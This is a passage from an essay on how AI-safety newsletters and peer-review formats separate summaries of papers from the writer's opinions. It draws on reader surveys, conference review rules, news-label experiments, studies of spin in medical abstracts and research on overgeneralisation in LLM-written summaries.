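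Against Moloch, a newsletter that reached issue 38 in August 2026, has shorter entries in a similar style. The "Top Pick" in that issue was a talk by two OpenAI employees on the Hugging Face incident. The entry has one sentence describing the talk and two evaluating it.

| Newsletter | Where the writer's judgement appears | Active at least until |
|---|---|---|
| Pope's roundups | Under "My opinion" | July 2023 |
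| Apart's ML Safety Updates | Unlabelled, in the summary | October 2022 |
| EA Forum and LessWrong summaries | Little or none | 2023 |
| The Guardrail | Unlabelled, in the summary | February 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter | Often in bold opening sentences | November 2026 |
| Clark's Import AI | Headlines and "Why this matters" | October 2026 |
| ML Safety Newsletter | Mainly "Why This Matters" | Spring 2026 |
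| Gasteiger's AI Safety at the Frontier | Usually the last paragraph, unlabelled | January 2026 |
| Mowshowitz's posts | Throughout | October 2026 |
| Against Moloch | Throughout | August 2026 |

### The reviewer abstract

A planned journal called Alignment would deliberately combine description and evaluation. *An Alignment Journal* proposed that each accepted paper come with a "reviewer abstract", in which a reviewer explains who the paper is for, what it contributes and what its caveats are. The journal's founders reasoned that experts spend a lot of time on peer review, but readers usually learn only that a paper was accepted.

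*An alignment journal features and policies* describes a format in which the paper keeps its ordinary abstract and one reviewer writes a second, using anything from the review discussion. The journal's founders had already tried this for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, where they offered $100 for each reviewer abstract on top of the review fee. They asked for 150 to 500 words and told reviewers to avoid any overall assessment. Reviewers were supposed to describe a deficiency rather than call something weak, so that readers could reach their own verdict.

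The founders published three of the ODYSSEY abstracts as examples. In one of them, the reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, evaluates a theoretical paper mostly by describing it more exactly than its own abstract does. The paper is about how AI models' abilities grow with size, and its abstract says that general capabilities "emerge abruptly" once a model is large enough. Saurous repeats this result but explains that the paper leaves out training altogether and calculates how an ideal model would divide a fixed capacity between general and specialised skills. He adds that the paper doesn't explain why so many general skills appear suddenly above the threshold.

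The instruction to avoid an overall assessment is hard to follow. In another example, an anonymous reviewer calls a result "a fairly straightforward extension of known results, but one that is nonetheless useful", a judgement Shah might have put in an opinion.

As of December 2026, the journal itself doesn't appear to have published any papers, so the only known reviewer abstracts are from ODYSSEY. Only accepted papers would get one, so readers wouldn't see the reasons for a rejection, just as Shah's readers rarely saw why he had skipped a paper.

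Authors wouldn't have to endorse a reviewer abstract, but if they couldn't persuade the reviewer or the editors to change it, they could withdraw the paper and nothing would appear. This gives them some power over the criticism as well as the description, whereas Shah let authors comment on his opinions but decided himself what to publish. The founders had worried that reviewers and authors would fight over the ODYSSEY abstracts, but found very little conflict. Perhaps the authors accepted specific criticism more easily than a general verdict, or perhaps the reviewers were careful not to upset them.

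## Does separating summary from opinion help readers?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on the Alignment Newsletter's format. The evidence comes from the newsletter's history, a small reader survey, and studies of peer review, news labels and medical abstracts, which each resemble the format in some way.

### What the format should achieve

Several expected benefits of separation could be tested. Readers should be able to reject the opinion and still use the summary. A researcher could check this by giving two groups the same summary with opposite opinions and asking both what the paper found. If the answers differed, the opinion would have affected how readers understood the summary. Readers should also be less likely to remember the writer's judgement as one of the paper's findings, and critics who have to summarise a paper first should misread it less often.

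Separating summary from opinion should also let authors check the summary, and the newsletter's record is good evidence that they can. Christiano approved a draft, and Yudkowsky and Ngo corrected one in detail. Authors can also correct text that mixes the two, but they first have to work out which sentences are meant to represent their views. Separation also makes it easier to divide the work. In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah considered letting anyone submit summaries while he wrote the opinions, since fixing a summary might be easier than writing one.

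However, a writer still makes judgments in a summary by choosing what to cover and stress, and Shah also filtered out claims he thought were wrong. A calm restatement can make a weak claim sound more settled than it did in the original, especially when readers trust the researcher restating it. Readers who stop before the opinion get only the authors' case.

Interleaved commentary puts each objection next to the claim it addresses, so readers don't have to remember the claim or go back to find it. This is a small advantage in a short entry. Shah's summary of "Implicit extortion" is three sentences long, so the reader still has the claim in mind when the objection arrives. After five paragraphs on a proof method, the reader may have to look for it again. Separating summary from opinion therefore probably became more of a disadvantage as Shah's summaries got longer.

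### The exchange about information cascades

In 2019 Shah asked readers whether he was underestimating the risk of an information cascade. One reader thought the risk was very low, mainly because it was clear that Shah's opinion differed from the views of the papers' authors, which the reader believed did a lot to prevent uncritical agreement. Shah replied that journalism has the same property, and he still saw people agree uncritically with journalists. He admitted that those people weren't experts, but he was worried about researchers reading outside their own area, so he thought the comparison more or less held.

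The reader also argued that some agreement would be healthy, because if nothing in the newsletter ever won wide acceptance, either the field wasn't settling questions or the newsletter was leaving out the ideas the field could agree on. Shah answered that he would be glad for his correct opinions to spread and didn't care too much how they did, but he was asking about the times when he was wrong.

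Shah put more trust in his readers' habits than in the format. He agreed with the reader's last reason, that people in this field are unusually alert to cascades, and said that this broke the analogy with journalism. He called it the main reason he wasn't too worried, though he didn't feel confident it was enough.

Shah probably had the stronger argument about separation. Labeling his opinion stops readers from mistaking it for the authors' view, but a cascade can still happen if researchers knowingly adopt his view because they trust him.

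Shah's guess about why he got so few comments makes this more plausible. He thought the most likely explanation was that he told people things they hadn't known but agreed with once he said them. He also wrote that his opinions were becoming more stable, mainly because he had started the newsletter while new to the field, so some early readers may have picked up views he later dropped. One commenter wanted to know whether he still considered his top picks important a year later, and Shah thought about writing a review every 25 issues, partly to find out.

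The reader who had played down the risk also suggested having two or more contributors write different opinions on the same paper. The reader thought this would "probably kill the cascade dead" for that paper and remind people to evaluate other papers for themselves. The format suits this remedy because one summary can serve all the opinions. The remedy would work less well if the second contributor had formed his views by reading the newsletter.

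### What readers liked

Shah's 2021 survey asked readers to rate parts of the newsletter on a five-point scale from "Useless" to "This is amazing!"

| Part of the newsletter | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Newsletter overall | 4.47 |
| Regular summaries | 4.27 |
| Highlights | 4.02 |
| Opinions | 3.95 |
| Source of interesting things to read | 3.91 |
| Long summaries (a whole issue on one topic) | 3.88 |

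In 2019 Shah called opinions probably the key feature, but two years later readers ranked them below regular summaries. Both could be right. Shah argued that an outsider can tell readers something the authors can't, and a minority of readers may value that highly while others skip it. He published only averages, which would hide such a split.

The low score for long summaries surprised Shah, because people had told him unprompted that they especially liked them. This mismatch is a reason to treat the other praise he received with caution. In the comments on the retrospective, one reader called both the summaries and the opinions extremely helpful. Another, a self-described relative layperson, said the difference in viewpoint between the papers and Shah's entries helped them keep track of the field. The second comment comes closest to supporting the separation of summary from opinion, but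 it comes from one person.

The 66 respondents, from a list of about 2,400 subscribers, were disproportionately people in the field. These are the readers Shah worried about in 2019, but he asked them what they found useful, and people can find an opinion useful while absorbing it uncritically. None of them saw a version that mixed summary and opinion, so the ratings can't show whether separating the two helped.

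### The same rule in peer review

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has a rule very close to Shah's in its 2026 review form. Reviewers begin with a brief summary, which may not criticise the paper and which its authors "should generally agree" with. Reviewers then give strengths and weaknesses in a separate field. They also may not paste in the abstract, because the summary should come from their own understanding, so Pope's copied abstracts would not be allowed.

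Authors at NeurIPS can answer each review in up to 10,000 characters before the final decision, so they always have a chance to correct the reviewer's summary. Shah often gave authors this chance, but not always. NeurIPS authors have a stronger reason to use the space to answer criticisms, though, because those affect whether the paper is accepted.

ICML, another large machine learning conference, uses the same wording in its main review form. For position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting technical results, it has a stricter rule that neither the authors nor other readers should dispute the summary. This rule excludes praise that Shah's rule would allow.

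The reviewer instructions from AAAI, a general AI conference, recommend a summary of four to ten sentences that shows the reviewer has understood the paper. The summary should give "the best possible interpretation" of the paper before any criticism, and identify the conclusion that the authors claim "or could" claim. A critic who does this is less likely to attack a straw man. But the summary may describe a better paper than the one the authors wrote, which would mislead anyone who reads only the summary.

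The organisers of all three conferences evidently think that a critic should describe a paper before judging it, but their instructions aren't evidence that reviewers who follow them make fewer mistakes. Reviews also have a different audience from newsletter entries. The people who decide on a paper can read it and compare each review with others, whereas many of Shah's readers relied on his summary alone.

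### Labels on news and opinion

Shah's comparison with journalism assumed that newspapers clearly separate news from opinion, but many didn't. The Duke Reporters' Lab (Poynter, 2017) studied 49 American publications, 25 of them local newspapers and the rest national news and opinion sites. It found inconsistent terms and missing labels, and some publications mixed "opinion" in with topics such as "politics". In a 2018 survey reported by the American Press Institute, 42% of people said the news reporting they saw seemed closer to commentary than to just the facts. People's uncritical belief in journalism is therefore weak evidence that clear labels fail.

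Experiments with clear labels are more informative, and mostly discouraging. *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility* (Peacock, Masullo and Stroud, 2022) reports two online experiments in which readers paid little attention to the labels, and the labels didn't change how credible they found a story. A label that explained the story type did improve recall. *Story labels alone won't restore trust* (Manafy, 2019) gives figures that probably come from one of the same experiments.

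| What readers saw | Correctly recalled the label, or that there was none | Couldn't recall whether there was a label |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 25% | 63% |
| Label above the story | 24% | 58% |
| Explanatory label inside the story | 66% | 24% |

The explanatory label differed from the ordinary one in both position and content, so the figures don't show which difference helped. Shah's label, "Rohin's opinion", was better placed because it appeared exactly where the opinion began. But it didn't explain the rule, which he set out only in issue 149, three years after the newsletter started. His regular readers probably noticed the label more often than these figures suggest, because they saw it every week, while the people in the experiment saw only one story.

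These experiments measured attention, recall and credibility, but not whether labelling an opinion made readers less likely to repeat it as fact.

### Spin and caveats in medical abstracts

Medical researchers have studied what happens when a short account of a study is too favourable, which is closer to Shah's problem. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron and colleagues (2014) took published cancer trials that had found no statistically significant effect on their main outcome but had spin in the abstract's conclusion. They rewrote each abstract without the spin and randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one version or the other.

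On a scale from 0 to 10, clinicians who read the version with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). But they rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous, and they were more interested in reading the full article. The effect on perceived benefit is small, and the interval almost reaches zero. The clinicians' lower opinion of the trial's rigor apparently didn't stop the spin from improving their view of the treatment.

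Patients and caregivers may be more vulnerable to spin. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (2019), Boutron, Haneef and colleagues gave them news stories with or without spin and asked how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. For stories about preclinical studies, the average answer was 7.5 out of 10 with spin and 5.8 without. For early non-randomised trials, it was 7.6 with spin and 5.8 without.

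A faithful summary can repeat a paper's spin. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* followed 41 trials from the scientific article to the press release and the news. Of 17 abstracts with spin, 16 led to press releases and news items with the same spin. Only three of the 24 abstracts without spin had press releases that added some. Most of the distortion therefore began with the authors, who would presumably have approved a summary that repeated it.

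The format is meant to let the opinion correct such a summary. *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* (2014) reports the trial that comes closest to testing this. The researchers took 30 abstracts of systematic reviews, all with conclusions in favour of a treatment, and wrote one or two sentences for each about the weaknesses of the evidence. The typical statement had 27 words, and most had their own heading. The researchers then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read an abstract with or without the added statement.

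The statements of limitations made no detectable difference. Average confidence in the results was 4.4 out of 10 with them and 4.6 without, and the confidence interval ruled out a fall of more than about 0.7 points. Ratings of the treatment's benefit hardly changed either.

Shah's opinions might do better for several reasons. The clinicians were experienced and had little confidence in the reviews to begin with, so they may already have allowed for the usual weaknesses. The limitations were brief and neutral, and the abstract's favourable conclusion came straight after them. Shah's opinions came last, and he could explain why a weakness mattered and what he believed instead.

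Clinicians responded when researchers changed the conclusion, but not when researchers put a caveat near it. The comparison is loose because the two trials used different kinds of abstract. If the pattern holds for newsletters, Shah may have protected readers more by removing doubtful claims from his summaries than by disputing them in his opinions. That would complicate the case for separating summary from opinion, because readers couldn't see which claims he had removed.

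It would also rely heavily on his judgement. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* notes that it isn't always easy to distinguish a balanced account of a trial from an attempt to mislead. Direct evidence about readers is scarce even in medicine. The systematic review *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* covered 35 reports, and only two of them looked at how spin affects readers' interpretation.

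### Summaries written by machines

A language model can now write the summary in an entry in seconds, so the accuracy of these summaries matters to anyone reviving the format. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions broader than the source supported. For example, a model might turn "the drug helped patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients".

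Most of the models overgeneralised even when told to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high for the models' summaries as for summaries written by people. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are a poor guide to summaries written in late 2026. The type of error matters more here, because a broader conclusion usually makes a paper look better. Its authors might well let the error pass, and the summary could then satisfy Shah's rule and still be wrong.

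In a trial for its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each paper an AI-generated review, clearly labelled and without a rating, in addition to two human reviews. Authors could respond to the AI review. After the discussion, an AI system also summarised where the reviewers agreed and disagreed, but only senior committee members could see that summary. The authors and ordinary reviewers, who were best placed to notice mistakes in it, could not correct them.

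Language models also weaken the argument that writing a summary proves a critic has understood the work, since a reviewer can now get a competent summary without reading the paper. NeurIPS lets reviewers use only the language model it provides, and only on papers for which it has given permission. For 2026 it planned an experiment in which every reviewer would have the model's help on some papers but not others. Reviewers have to write a summary either way, so the organisers could ask authors which summaries they agree with.
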